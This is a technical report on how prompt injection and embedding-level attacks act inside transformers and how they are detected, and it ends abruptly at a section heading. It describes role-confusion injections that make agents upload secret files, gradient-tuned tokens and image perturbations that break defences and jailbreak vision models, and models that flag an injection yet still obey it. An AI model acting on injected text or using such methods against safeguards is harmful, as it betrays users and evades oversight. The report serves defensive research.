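# Telling prompt injection from embedding-level attacks: where each acts in a transformer and how each is detected

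## What a language model reads and how attention uses it

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs in which a model calls tools such as a browser or a mail client) all rely on repeating this operation. Much of their input comes from strangers, through web pages, attachments, emails and the output of other programs. Whoever writes that material can try to steer the model in one of two ways. In a prompt injection, the material contains an instruction in words, and the model carries it out. In an embedding-level attack, the attacker adjusts the material until the numbers it produces inside the model push the output toward what the attacker wants, and a reader would find no such instruction in it. Both attacks act on the transformer, the design that *Attention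 Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation and that nearly all language models now use.

### From web page to answer

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a photograph on it. Ordinary software outside the model fetches the page and extracts the text. It usually drops colours, font sizes and layout, so words that a browser would show in white on white can look like the rest of the extracted text. The software then joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the extracted text into one string.

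A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a pair of open-weight models (anyone can download their internal numbers) with a vocabulary of 201,088 entries. Each entry has its own row in a large table. This row is the token's embedding, a list of 2,880 numbers in gpt-oss. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. SentinelOne, a security company, gives the example of "attack" and "exploit", which lie close together, while "chair" lies far away. The table carries no information about word order, so the model has to add it. The original transformer added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding.

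The photograph also becomes vectors in the model's context, but a vision encoder produces them. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 × 16, and a last step converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width that the language model uses. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL does something similar, and according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors then join the context as a word's embedding would. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the next model in that line also adds visual information directly to the running computation in the first three layers.

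An attacker has much more freedom when editing an image than when editing text. With text, the attacker can only choose among the fixed rows of the embedding table. An image at Gemma's input size has about 2.4 million colour values, and small changes to them can move the resulting 256 vectors almost continuously.

Text and image positions then pass through the same stack of layers, 36 in the larger gpt-oss model and 24 in the smaller. Each position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) writes the attention part of the step, leaving out a normalisation, as

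xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the residual stream at layer i and hᵢⱼ is the contribution of that layer's jth attention head. An attention head is a unit that decides how much each position in the input contributes to the processing of another. A feed-forward network in each layer then works on every position separately, so in this design only the heads carry information from the web page to the place where the answer forms. Researchers call all the numbers that the model computes along the way its activations.

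The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so later text cannot change what the heads computed for earlier text. Serving software therefore stores two of the vectors each head needs, the keys and values, in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache contains numbers, not words. In gpt-oss, it takes 1,024 numbers per token per layer (8 keys and 8 values of 64 numbers each).

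After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model makes tool calls in the same way, by generating tokens in an agreed format, and the surrounding software executes them. A disturbance in the model's arithmetic can therefore lead to an action such as sending an email.

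### How a head divides its attention

From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the position it is updating with the keys of the positions available to it, and the better a key matches, the more of that position's value goes into the result. For all positions at once, Vaswani and colleagues' formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

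The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing by √d stops these dot products from growing large merely because the vectors have many entries. The softmax raises e to the power of each of the resulting scores and divides by the total, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

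Suppose an attention head has d = 64, as in both the original transformer and gpt-oss, so √d = 8. The head is updating the position where the answer will start. For simplicity, it draws on only three positions: one from the developer's instructions, one from the user's request and one from the web page. Their dot products are 16, 8 and 0, and dividing by 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11. Dividing each exponential by the total gives weights of about 0.67 for the instructions, 0.24 for the request and 0.09 for the web page, so the web page has little influence on the update.

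If the third score rises from 0 to 4 and the others stay the same, its exponential becomes 54.60, the total becomes 64.71, and the weights become about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84. The developer's instruction matches the query exactly as well as before, but it loses five sixths of its weight because the weights must sum to 1. If one entry of the three value vectors is 1, 0 and −1 respectively, the head's contribution to that entry changes from 0.58 to −0.73. The web page now determines the sign of that contribution, which could affect whether the model continues the summary or does something else.

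Either a persuasive sentence or a tuned vector can cause such a shift. The sentence contains words that, after a few layers of processing, yield a key close to what the head's query matches, perhaps because they read like a request from the user. To make the tuned vector, an attacker adjusts pixel values until some image position yields a key with the same property. From the softmax onwards, the arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a weight of 0.84 could come from either. It could also come from ordinary reading, since a model that answers a question about a web page has to give weight to the page. Only measurement can settle whether patterns across many heads separate attacks from ordinary reading.

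Real models are much larger than the example. The larger gpt-oss model has 64 query heads in each of 36 layers, 2,304 in all, and a shift in one of them may change nothing. The formula also varies between models. OpenAI gave each gpt-oss head an extra learned term in the softmax denominator, which lets the head put little weight on every token, and alternate layers can reach back only 128 tokens. Some newer models use the formula in only a minority of their layers. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that the language model in Qwen3.5 has three layers of "linear" attention, which needs less computation, for every layer of full attention.

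### Why nothing separates instructions from data

In the example, two of the three positions held text that the application trusts, and one held text from a stranger. The head applied the same computation to all three. In the preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, independent researchers Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) split the attention sum into a trusted and an untrusted contribution and observed that both reach the model's decisions by the same path. The embedding step at the start doesn't distinguish trusted from untrusted text either. The model uses one embedding table for all text, so the word "send" has the same 2,880 numbers in a developer's instructions as on a stranger's web page.

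Models such as gpt-oss receive special tokens that label where each message begins and ends and who its author is. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to resolve conflicts between messages in a fixed order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A web page arrives as tool output, so it ranks lowest. But the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text, and they influence it only through the same attention heads. The ranking is a tendency the model acquired in training, and nothing in the architecture enforces it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that the style of a passage could outweigh its label in the models they examined.

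Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data and the database runs it. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the supplied value as a command, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't have an equivalent barrier, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

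Pant and colleagues go further and claim to prove that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. One step of the proof limits how accurately anyone could guess whether a given internal vector came from trusted or untrusted text. If both sources are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of vectors and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At TV = 0.9, even an ideal guesser is wrong 5% of the time. The distributions clearly overlap for raw embeddings, since instructions and data share a vocabulary. For the vectors deeper in the model, which reflect context and are the ones that matter, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. The result is a reason to distrust any promise of complete prevention from within the model, but it doesn't show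 how often an attack would succeed in practice and is a weak guide to how well a partial defense might work.

The preprint lists exceptions to the argument: models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models with hard masks that forbid attention from one to the other, and systems in which a separate program decides whether a tool call goes ahead. *ASIDE* (2025) separates instructions from data less strictly. It rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that a word has different numbers as data than as an instruction. This marks every data token, which standard models don't do, but the same layers still process everything, so what the model does with the mark depends on training.

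### The two attacks, and the terms for measuring them

Prompt injection here means an attack in which text that the model should treat as data contains an instruction, and the model follows it. It is indirect when the text comes from a page, file, email or tool result. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve the application. The instruction may be invisible on the page, but anyone who extracts the text can read and understand it.

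An embedding-level attack works through its numerical effect on embeddings, attention or activations, and not through an instruction that a reader could state. The most common carrier is an image with many tiny changes. Its perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker allows to any one value. An epsilon of 8/255 means that no colour value changes by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Other carriers are an altered key-value cache and a soft prompt, which is a sequence of optimised embeddings that goes straight into the model and matches no actual text. An image can also carry a prompt injection, so the file type does not identify the attack. For example, a photograph of a sign with a legible order on it is a prompt injection if the model obeys the order.

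Writers also use "embedding-level" and similar terms for attacks on the vector databases behind search tools, and SentinelOne uses "embedding manipulation" for attacks in which the attacker tunes a string of ordinary tokens without modifying any vector directly. In this report, "embedding-level" always has the meaning defined above.

Numerical attacks are far easier to tune when the attacker can see how each change affects the model's internal values. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) call access white-box when the attacker knows the architecture and weights, as anyone can with a Llama or DeepSeek model, and black-box when the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, as with Anthropic's Claude. Prompt injection needs only black-box access.

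The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Ye and colleagues planted an ordinary injection in a web page that an agent had to summarise, and counted a success whenever the agent uploaded a secret file to an outside server. The rate was 26% for gpt-oss-20b and between 0 and 2% for the other models. Each rate applies only to a particular attack, model and definition of success. It can be quite different under an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

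A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.0. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless inputs score 0.5 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Many of the detectors are probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations or attention values. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.82 in an exploratory test of one probe on a Qwen and a Gemma model. Even a detector with a much higher AUROC can perform poorly in practice, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare attacks are. If one page in ten thousand is hostile, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages will raise about a hundred false alarms for each real attack.

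## How an injected instruction takes effect

In the earliest prompt injections, the user typed the hostile instruction into a chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced the indirect form, which lets an attacker affect a user without interacting with the model. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it on applications they had built and on real ones such as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant.

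The demonstrations showed that models follow injected instructions. To find out why, researchers have since studied the internals of open-weight models, mainly examining whose writing the injected text resembles in the model's activations and how much attention the text receives.

### Role confusion

Ye and colleagues explain prompt injection as role confusion. They argue that a model infers who wrote a passage largely from how the passage sounds, so it obeys text that sounds like a user as it would obey a user, even when the text is inside tags that mark it as tool output.

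To test this, Ye and colleagues needed a probe to measure which role a model's activations assign to each token. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe because tags and style go together. User messages, for example, carry user tags and also sound like users. So for each model, the researchers took 250 passages of non-conversational web text and wrapped each one in five different sets of tags, for the system, the user, the model's own reasoning, the assistant and a tool. The five copies contain identical words, so any consistent difference in the activations must come from the tags.

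They then trained a classifier, the role probe, to tell the copies apart. It reads the activations h at one token and gives each role r a probability:

P(r) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ·h + bₛ)

Training fits the weights wᵣ and the constant bᵣ, and the sum in the denominator runs over all roles. Attention heads use the same softmax function. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role a token's "Userness" and name the other roles' probabilities the same way.

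The probe could learn only the effect of the tags from its training data, yet it also responds to style. In a conversation about gardening, the passages in which gpt-oss-20b reasoned to itself scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags. The mismatch that matters for an agent is user-style text inside tool tags, which Ye and colleagues measured on 200 conversations in each of four open-weight models. Average Userness was between 84% and 100% under the correct tags and between 76% and 88% under tool tags. The tool role never scored more than 20%.

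Position is also a cue to a text's role. When Ye and colleagues placed a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens into a conversation, it scored only about 5% for the system role in gpt-oss-20b's activations, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100%.

Ye and colleagues next tested how these scores relate to behaviour. They wrote 212 framings for a single command, an order to upload a file of secrets. Some framings explicitly claimed that the command came from the user, some that it came from a tool, and some made no claim. In each trial, they put a framed command into one of ten Wikipedia articles and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the article. They averaged Userness over the command's tokens alone, so a framing could raise the score only by changing how the model represented the same words. Over 1,000 trials, the attack success rate rose almost steadily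 with Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

Userness predicts whether an attack succeeds even among framings that claim the same role. Ye and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression that held the claimed role constant, since framings that claim to speak for the user might work better for reasons unrelated to Userness. The coefficient on Userness was 6.01 (standard error 1.30), so an increase of 0.1 in Userness multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8.

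A second set of 626 attempts used text that imitated the model's own reasoning. The success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest scores for the reasoning role and 90% in the group with the highest. Paraphrases that kept the argument but dropped the style cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%, so the quality of the argument seems to have mattered much less than the style.

However, this account doesn't explain why gpt-oss-120b resisted an ordinary injection far better than gpt-oss-20b in the earlier test. User-style text under tool tags kept 85% Userness in the larger model, hardly less than in the smaller one. Ye and colleagues attribute the resistance to memorisation. In their view, the models learned to recognise familiar attacks during training, and an unfamiliar one may still get through. This is plausible, but it means that high Userness alone doesn't determine whether a model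 will obey. The 1,000 trials also all ran on gpt-oss-20b, the most susceptible model in the earlier test.

### Testing the cause by steering

The regression can't rule out that a framing raises Userness and, separately, makes the model more compliant. Activation steering is a more direct test, in which the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes.

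In a first replication, steering along the role probe's direction didn't change the success rate by a statistically significant amount, and neither did steering along the difference between reasoning-style text and its plain paraphrases. A probe can tell roles apart using a direction that the model doesn't use.

An informal follow-up in the summer of 2026 constructed the vector differently. The experimenters recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations on the same command in two settings, once after a claim that it came from the user and once after a claim that it came from a tool. The steering vector was the difference between the two averages:

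v = mean(h after user claim) − mean(h after tool claim)

In trials where the framing attributed the command to a tool, adding v at layer 11 with increasing strength raised the attack success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%, well above what random vectors achieved. Subtracting v in trials that attributed the command to the user lowered the rate to almost zero.

This is the best evidence so far that the internal representation of role affects obedience rather than just correlating with it. It comes from one model and one kind of attack, with 50 runs at each strength. The vector also captures every other difference between the two settings, which could include a general readiness to act on what follows. The causal question is still open for text that imitates the model's reasoning, because nobody has found a vector that works.

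### The route through attention

The userness of the injected tokens can affect the answer only through the attention heads. *IterInject* (2026) tested this link on Qwen3.5-27B, using 90 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks. Of these attacks, 28 had succeeded, 30 had partly succeeded and 32 had failed. Attention to the injected text was concentrated in layers 31 to 47, where a few heads gave it much more weight in the successful attacks than in the failed ones.

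Blocking all attention to the payload in the middle-to-late layers reversed 32% of the successful injections, compared with 14% for early layers and 11% for late ones. A second test raised or lowered the payload's attention scores in the middle-to-late layers by a constant before the softmax. At the strongest settings, lowering the scores reversed 36% of the successful injections, and raising them made 47% of the failed ones succeed.

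Since the intervention works in both directions, attention in these layers probably helps cause the attacks to succeed. But the percentages for the block represent only nine, four and three cases out of 28, and two thirds of the successful attacks still succeeded with the block in place, possibly because earlier layers had already copied part of the instruction to positions outside the payload, which the block doesn't cover.

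*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) examines attention in a delayed form of injection, where a document induces an assistant with long-term memory to store a false fact about its user, and that fact influences later conversations. In every model susceptible to the attack, the payload received more attention in successful attempts than in failed ones. Average attention, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.4 in successful attempts and 0.8 in failed ones for Qwen-3.6-35B, and 0.8 and 0.5 for Gemma-4-26B.

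The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which gave the payload noticeable attention but never stored the false memory, although the researchers tested it on only a limited set of cases. The file uploads show that the model is not immune to injection in general. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that an attack succeeds only if the payload gets attention and the model mistakes it for an instruction to act on. The gpt-oss-20b result supports the second condition. The evidence for the first is a comparison of averages, so some individual attacks may have succeeded with little attention.

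The location of the difference varied with the architecture. In models that alternate between local and global attention, it appeared as sharp peaks in the global layers, while models with full attention throughout showed a smoother separation in early layers. Anyone monitoring particular layers or heads would therefore have to locate them again for each model. The activations had more in common across models. After a rotation aligned the activations of two models, a probe trained on one detected attacks in the other with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.85. A simpler alignment gave between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance.

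### Noticing an injection and obeying it

A model can represent an injection as suspicious and still follow it. To separate recognising an injection from following it, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, from the security company Operant AI, compared 2,000 attacks per model with 1,000 harmless inputs and scored successful and failed attacks separately. One measure, taken from *Attention Tracker* (2024), captures the "distraction effect", a shift of attention away from the user's instruction. On a Qwen model, it distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs with an AUROC of 0.95, but failed attacks with only 0.69. A probe trained to detect injections showed the reverse pattern, with 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. Both patterns also appeared on a Gemma model.

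A likely explanation is that blatant attacks are easy to recognise and therefore easy to refuse, while successful attacks take over the answer without looking as much like attacks. The adapted role probe's results fit this explanation, since it scored better on successful attacks in both models. But successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording, length or type, and the researchers had deliberately replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions.

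*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* summarises more direct evidence from an experiment by Dong and colleagues on Qwen3-8B. They examined 634 turns in which the model encountered an injection and a probe detected this in its activations. In 47% of them, the model's text explicitly identified the risk, but its action did nothing to defend against it. A model's statement that a page looks suspicious is therefore weak evidence that it will ignore the page.

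### Text tuned to capture attention

An attacker with access to the model's weights can use a computer to search for extra tokens that make a readable instruction more effective, instead of relying on wording found by hand. The result usually looks like an ordinary sentence next to a string of gibberish. This report still counts it as prompt injection because anyone can read the instruction, although the gibberish affects the model only through its numerical effect.

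The standard search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), looks for tokens that raise the probability of an output the attacker has chosen. It uses gradients, which describe how the output would respond to a tiny change in an embedding, to decide which tokens to try. But replacing a token swaps in a different row of the embedding table, and the gradient may be a poor predictor of the effect of this much larger change. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets et al., 2025) compared GCG with a version that chose its candidates at random and found no meaningful difference on average across 50 examples.

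Their own attack, ASTRA, starts with a different target, a score for each head that equals 1 minus the total attention the final position gives to the payload. If the web page is the payload in the earlier three-position example, its original weight of 0.09 gives a score of 0.91, and its later weight of 0.84 gives 0.16. ASTRA searches for surrounding tokens that lower this score, counting heads more heavily when their attention has more influence on the chosen output. A conventional GCG search then continues from those tokens. The idea is that a model which attends only to the attacker's instruction will follow it, because it has no competing instruction left.

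Pandya and colleagues tried ASTRA on models protected by SecAlign and StruQ, two defences that train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as data. Both had reduced the success of handwritten injections to nearly zero. An attack counted as successful if the model's output began with one fixed, harmless word. Against SecAlign, the attack success rates over 40 examples were as follows:

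| Tuned tokens | Llama-3 8B, GCG | Llama-3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With 20 tokens, the gap is eight successes against five on Llama-3, which could easily be chance, and 30 against 13 on Mistral. The number of tokens also matters a great deal, since GCG with 35 tokens did better on Llama-3 than ASTRA with 20. An attacker who controls a web page has room for far more than 35 tokens, so a defence tested at a single short length may look stronger than it is.

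StruQ was weaker, and GCG alone succeeded against it on 28 of the 40 examples with Mistral and 23 with Llama-3. Pandya and colleagues ran ASTRA only on the remaining 12 Mistral and 17 Llama-3 examples, and it succeeded on 10 and 8 of them. An attacker who tried both methods would have succeeded on 38 of the 40 examples with Mistral and 31 with Llama-3, but these totals are not success rates for ASTRA alone.

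Tuned tokens seem to redirect attention even when the attacker optimises only for the model's output. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) describes a search of this kind that works through successive training stages of a defended model. As the search progressed, the final model's attention moved steadily from the user's prompt to the injected text. The measurement covered only heads already known to shift this way under injection, so the behaviour of the other heads is unknown.

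ASTRA assumes that the attacker has the model's complete weights, knows about any filters around it, and knows the full prompt, including the user's request. Pandya and colleagues say that knowing the prompt is often unrealistic, and they assume it to represent the strongest possible attacker. Someone who plants text on a public page normally doesn't know what a visitor will ask an assistant to do with it. The test set also started with 50 examples, but 10 exceeded the available hardware, probably the longer ones, because ASTRA's memory use grows with the square of the input length. The experiments also didn't cover attacks whose output depends on the conversation, such as leaking a user's private data, where the attacker can't fix the target words in advance.

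## How a perturbed image, sound or embedding takes effect

The tuned text described so far still came with a readable instruction, but an attacker who can alter an image or a recording doesn't need one. Small numerical changes to the file can make the model more likely to produce a chosen output, even though a person who looks or listens finds no request in it.

### Tuning values by gradient

The attacker starts with an ordinary image, a prompt and a target output, such as a particular sentence or tool call. The model computes how probable the target is, and the attacker converts this into a loss, a number that falls as the target becomes more probable:

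L(δ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x + δ, prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the image, δ is the list of changes to its colour values, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the target. For each colour value, the gradient of L gives the rate at which L changes as that value increases. The attacker moves each value a little in the direction that lowers L, cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient but does not change them.

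Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect, as a simplified example shows. An image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, three per pixel. Suppose moving any one of them from 0 to 1, its full range, would raise or lower the score of the attacker's target token by only 0.001. If the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, a single value can shift the score by about 0.00003. Moving every value in the helpful direction shifts the score by 338,688 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 10.6. In the softmax, that multiplies the token's odds by roughly 40,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.02.

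Real models aren't linear, so the gradient is a good guide only for small steps, and the attacker has to take many of them. Tuned changes still work far better than random ones in practice. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested both on an image-editing agent running on Qwen2.5-VL, with a budget of 16/255. Random noise moved the agent towards the attacker's plan in 2.7% of cases, and tuned noise did so in 94.2%.

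Text can't be changed in small steps, which may be why GCG did no better with its gradient than with random candidates. Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, point out that an attacker who wants to steer attention through text has to search over combinations of tokens, but can follow the gradient when changing image embeddings, because they vary continuously.

### Room to search

An image also gives the attacker far more options than a short text. There are 100,000²⁵ possible strings of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so picking one takes 25 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 415 bits, or yes-or-no choices. In a 336 × 336 colour image with a budget of 8/255, each of the 338,688 colour values can stay the same or move up or down by as many as 8 steps, which makes 17 options. Picking one version of the image therefore takes 338,688 × log₂ 17, or about 1.4 million bits. An attacker would need about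 83,000 tokens of text to have as many options.

These figures measure the size of the space an attacker can search, not how much control an attack achieves. The result for random noise suggests that most of the possible images would probably have little effect, and many differ only in ways that the vision encoder discards. LLaVA-1.5, an open-weight vision model that takes images of this size, reduces each one to 576 vectors before passing them to its language model.

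### How much output a changed embedding can control

To measure control more directly, Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed the embeddings of a text rather than using images. Fort took a context of random tokens and changed the embeddings of only the first *a* tokens, tuning the change to make the model continue with *t* specific tokens. These target tokens were also random, so the model would be unlikely to produce them without the change. The conference version, Fort (2025), *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, has the same core experiment.

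For each a, he found the target length at which the success rate, measured as the share of correct tokens, fell to 50%. This length, tₘₐₓ, grew in proportion to the number of embeddings under the attacker's control:

tₘₐₓ = κa

The constant κ, which Fort calls the attack multiplier, differs between models. In the open-weight model Pythia-1.4B, tₘₐₓ was 124 tokens for one controlled position, 262 for two, 511 for four and 910 for eight. His fit to these results gives a κ of about 119, although his summary of all the models gives 128. He describes this as determining about 119 output tokens exactly, which overstates the result, because on average only half the tokens are correct at that length.

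The full version of the law is tₘₐₓ = κfa/n, where f is the share of each embedding's entries that the attacker controls and n is the number of contexts in which the same change has to work, each with its own target. With one controlled position in Pythia-1.4B, tₘₐₓ fell from 124 tokens for one context to 17 for eight. Someone who plants a file for strangers to open faces a similar problem, because the file has to work with whatever the user asks. tₘₐₓ probably falls less if the attacker wants the same output every time.

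Fort explains κ by counting bits. An embedding of d numbers with p bits each gives the attacker dp bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂ V bits. If the attacker needs χ bits of input to fix one bit of output, then

κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

The smallest Pythia model has d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,304, so one embedding holds 8,192 bits and one output token holds about 15.6 bits. Its measured κ is 24.2, which corresponds to about 378 bits of output. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives a χ of about 21.7.

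If χ were the same for every model, κ would depend only on the width of the embeddings, apart from small differences in vocabulary. The evidence that χ is the same across models is weaker than the evidence for the straight line within a model. χ ranges from 15 to 25 in the Pythia family but is 49 for Microsoft's Phi-1. Pythia-2.8B also has wider embeddings than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ (105 versus 128).

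On the smallest Pythia model, Fort also compared changing embeddings with replacing whole tokens. Changing one embedding could control about 24 output tokens, while forcing a single output token took about eight replaced tokens, so embeddings were about 200 times as powerful per position. But tokens did better per bit, with a χ of 8.3 against 21.7, so the advantage of embeddings comes from the number of bits they offer. Fort also chose the replacement tokens greedily, one at a time, and a better search might narrow the gap.

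Placing more tokens between the changed embeddings and the target protects a model only slightly. In the smallest Pythia model, the effect stayed the same with up to about 100 tokens in between. Fort reports that with around 1,000 tokens in between, the first embedding could still determine about eight tokens.

The law doesn't account for a perturbation budget, which limits how far each number may change. An attacker using a real image has to stay within a pixel budget and work through a vision encoder, so the law gives at most an upper limit for that attacker.

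### Soft prompts, retrieval systems and images

A soft prompt is the most direct use of this kind of control. Anyone can insert one if they run the model on their own hardware or have access to an interface that accepts embeddings.

A web page can't deliver a soft prompt, because each token in its text maps to a fixed row of the embedding table. Even if a page printed every number in a soft prompt, the model would receive only the embeddings of the printed digits. The same applies to emails, text files and anything a user types into a chat box.

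Fort names two routes by which an attacker might still reach the vectors. One is a retrieval system that stores documents as vectors and adds them to the model's activations without converting them back to text. Whoever controls the retrieval pipeline has direct access to these vectors, but an outsider who only contributes a document has much less, because the system's encoder computes the vectors from the document's words. Search tools that paste the retrieved text into the prompt don't open this route.

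The other route is through a multimodal model, which is more practical for an outsider because they can deliver an image through a web page or an email. The attacker chooses only the pixels, and so can reach only the vectors that the encoder produces from images within the perturbation budget. Fort's claim that such models let an attacker modify the activations directly therefore overstates the attacker's freedom.

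### An image that draws attention away from the instructions

Li and colleagues tuned images to draw a vision model's attention away from the start of the prompt, where developers usually put safety instructions. Their attack is a jailbreak, meaning it aims to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse, and a single image works for many requests. On Qwen-VL, it succeeded 94.4% of the time on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, compared with 68.8% for an earlier image attack that targeted only the output.

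In LLaVA-1.5, the generated tokens gave 34% of their attention to the start of the prompt when the image was clean and 6% when it was tuned. The image's share rose from 9% to about 80%, while the share given to the user's question barely changed. The earlier three-position example showed a similar shift.

To test whether the loss of attention causes the jailbreak, Li and colleagues kept the tuned image and added a constant to the attention scores of the system prompt on Qwen-VL. On 50 requests, the success rate fell from 88% to 76% with the smallest constant, 84% with the middle one and 26% with the largest. This is good evidence that attention matters, but the effect did not increase steadily with the constant, and the largest constant also shortened the model's answers, so part of the drop may reflect a general disturbance.

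Describing the attack as "blinding" models to safety instructions is also slightly imprecise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL rely mainly on role markers rather than written safety rules. In these two models, the image draws attention away from the formatting that marks the model's role as an assistant in a conversation.

### Changing an answer and planting content

A jailbreak succeeds if the model gives any unsafe answer to the request. Making the model deliver a particular message to an unsuspecting user is harder. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately whether a perturbed image changed the model's answer and whether the answer contained what the attacker wanted.

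They chose seven messages, including a web address, an advertisement and a false claim about an election. For each message, they tuned images on groups of two, three or four open-weight models at once, using many questions so that the images would work whatever the user asked. A second, ready-made network converted each tuned image into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary pictures with a budget of 16/255. Four small models answered 15 harmless questions about the clean and perturbed pictures. This produced 6,615 pairs of answers across combinations of model group, message, picture, question and answering model.

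The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, according to an automatic comparison of the wording. A language model acting as judge found a substantial or complete change in 46.6%. The same judge found the attacker's message, verbatim or nearly so, in only two answers and a recognisable variant of it in 17. Together, these 19 cases make up 0.29% of the pairs. Another 31 answers contained only a theme loosely related to the message.

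The attacks succeeded most clearly on screenshots and scanned documents, where the attacker's content fitted the existing content. In one case, the user asked for all the text in a screenshot of Python code, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B described a web browser and included the attacker's address. In another, the picture was a shipping bill and the attacker's message was a request for a card number. DeepSeek-VL-1.3B described a payment receipt and invented an account number field and bank details, but never asked for the card number.

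Three of the four models changed their answers in at least 98.6% of pairs. BLIP-2 didn't change its answer in any of 2,205 pairs, even though Liu and Lao had included it in every group of models used for tuning. BLIP-2 may filter out the noise because it works at a lower resolution and passes only 32 vectors to its language model. The second network may also have lost the part of the signal that would have affected BLIP-2, or the tuning may have favoured the other models from the start. Liu and Lao did not run the experiment that would help to separate these explanations. They also compared the altered pictures with clean ones, so the overall rate of 66.4% includes any changes that random noise of the same strength would have caused.

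By the earlier method of counting, a picture at VisInject's resolution of 448 × 448 can hold about 3 million bits, yet the attack almost never delivered its message. Liu and Lao conclude that images of this kind can disrupt small models but almost always fail to plant a chosen phrase. This is fair for their own method but doesn't extend to all tuned images, because the second network wasn't tuned for any particular message and, they think, erased much of the specific wording. An attacker who tunes the final image directly on the model that will process it can do far better.

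### Visible signs and tuned noise in the same agents

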